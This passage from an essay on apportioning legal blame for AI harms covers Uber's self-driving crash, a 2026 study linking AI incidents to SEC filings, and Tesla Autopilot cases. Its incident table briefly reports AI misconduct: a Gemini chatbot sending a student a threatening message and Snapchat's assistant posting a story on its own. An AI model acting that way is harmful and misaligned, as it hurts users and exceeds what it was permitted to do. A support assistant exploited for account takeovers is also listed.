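This calculation covers only Uber and the driver, and assumes that due care required Uber to leave the automatic brakes on. An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash, so the expected loss if only Uber had been careless is about zero. If the 17 simulations fairly reflect the chance of avoiding the crash, the distracted driver alone would have caused 15% of the expected loss. The Shapley shares are then 42.5% for Uber and 57.5% for the driver. If Herzberg would also have survived the three slow impacts, the shares are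 closer to 50% each. These figures are rough, because the variations were not a random sample of possible crashes. Uber also had a reason to disable the brakes, which was to prevent two automated systems from interfering with each other.

Neither the driver's conviction nor Uber's settlement divided responsibility in this way. That was to be expected, because prosecutors do not divide guilt into shares, and Uber could also have been vicariously liable for the driver. The NTSB's report could not have determined each party's share of civil liability, because federal law bars its use as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

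### Who held each role in 1,901 incidents

Individual lawsuits can't show how often different companies hold the different roles. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) identified 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and compared 1,901 of them with the involved companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They used language models to identify three roles for each incident and checked a sample against a human coder's labels.

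They use the EU AI Act's terms, in which the "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system. In the PocketOS incident, Cursor would be the "provider", PocketOS the "deployer", and Anthropic the "upstream provider", which supplies a component such as the model.

The main results concern disclosure to investors and do not include a count of how often the roles fell to different parties, although the researchers released data from which someone could make one. They do describe seven incidents in full:

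| Incident | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion-detection tools read black faces as angrier | Microsoft and Face++ | The author of a study |
| Hackers took over Instagram accounts through a support assistant | Meta | Meta |
| The Gemini chatbot sent a student a threatening message | Google | None (private use) |
| Snapchat's assistant posted a story by itself | Snap | Snap |
| Advertising systems collected data from users under 18 | Meta | Meta |
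| A warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray | Unknown | Amazon |
| Speech recognition made more errors for black speakers | Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft | Stanford researchers |

One company held both roles in three of these seven incidents, and different parties held them in two. The incidents were chosen to illustrate patterns of disclosure, so they aren't evidence of how common each arrangement is. A simple count of roles would also be misleading, because blame doesn't have to be divided whenever two parties hold them. In both incidents with separate parties, the "deployers" were researchers testing the systems for bias, who would bear no blame under any sensible division.

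Identifying the parties is often harder than dividing blame among them. The records included no provider or deployer for 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use (45%). Deployers also seem harder to identify than providers. Two language models had agreement scores of 0.86–0.92 when identifying providers but 0.66–0.84 for deployers, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The databases also differ on who counts as a deployer. One listed the Instagram hackers as deployers alongside Meta.

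Including upstream providers added only 53 incidents to the 1,901. The true number is probably higher, because the comparison covered only companies that file with the Commission, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, and journalists don't always report whose model a product uses.

The filings could also help a court decide what a company knew. Companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents where they were the provider, 38% where they were both provider and deployer, and 24% where they were only the deployer. This fits the view that developers know more about what can go wrong, although deployers may simply describe the same risks in more general terms. Tesla disclosed the risk of overreliance and unsafe use in February 2016, three years before the Key Largo crash, so it is hard to argue that a driver's misplaced trust was unforeseeable. But a general warning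 to investors doesn't prove that the company knew how to prevent such misplaced trust.

When several companies shared a role, Allmendinger and colleagues divided the incident equally among them so that it counted only once. This is a sensible way to compile statistics, but the result is not a finding about blame. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) studies cases in which an AI system's traits did not match what workers wanted, and attributes 73.6% of them to developers. It counts a developer as responsible whenever the developer designed the system with at least one trait that workers would not have chosen. The figure therefore measures how often that happened, not how large the developer's share of the harm was.

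### How few percentages there are

Of the five disputes described here in most detail, only *Benavides* has produced published percentages of blame. *Moffatt* had one defendant, the families in the Character.AI and Uber cases settled, and nobody has divided the loss at Hugging Face. *Benavides* also produced the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash. Jurors in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash put no blame on Tesla.

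Tesla has since settled other cases before a jury could decide them. In September 2026 it reached a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash in California, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). A Model S on Autopilot had hit a parked fire engine at about 70 miles per hour, killing the driver and severely injuring his passenger, who was his brother.

A verdict in that case would have been a useful comparison with *Benavides*, because the victims were in different positions. If a California jury had also found Tesla 33% at fault and the driver 67%, the driver's family could have recovered only a third of the loss from his death. The brother, if not at fault, could have collected all his medical costs and lost earnings from Tesla, but only a third of his damages for pain and suffering.
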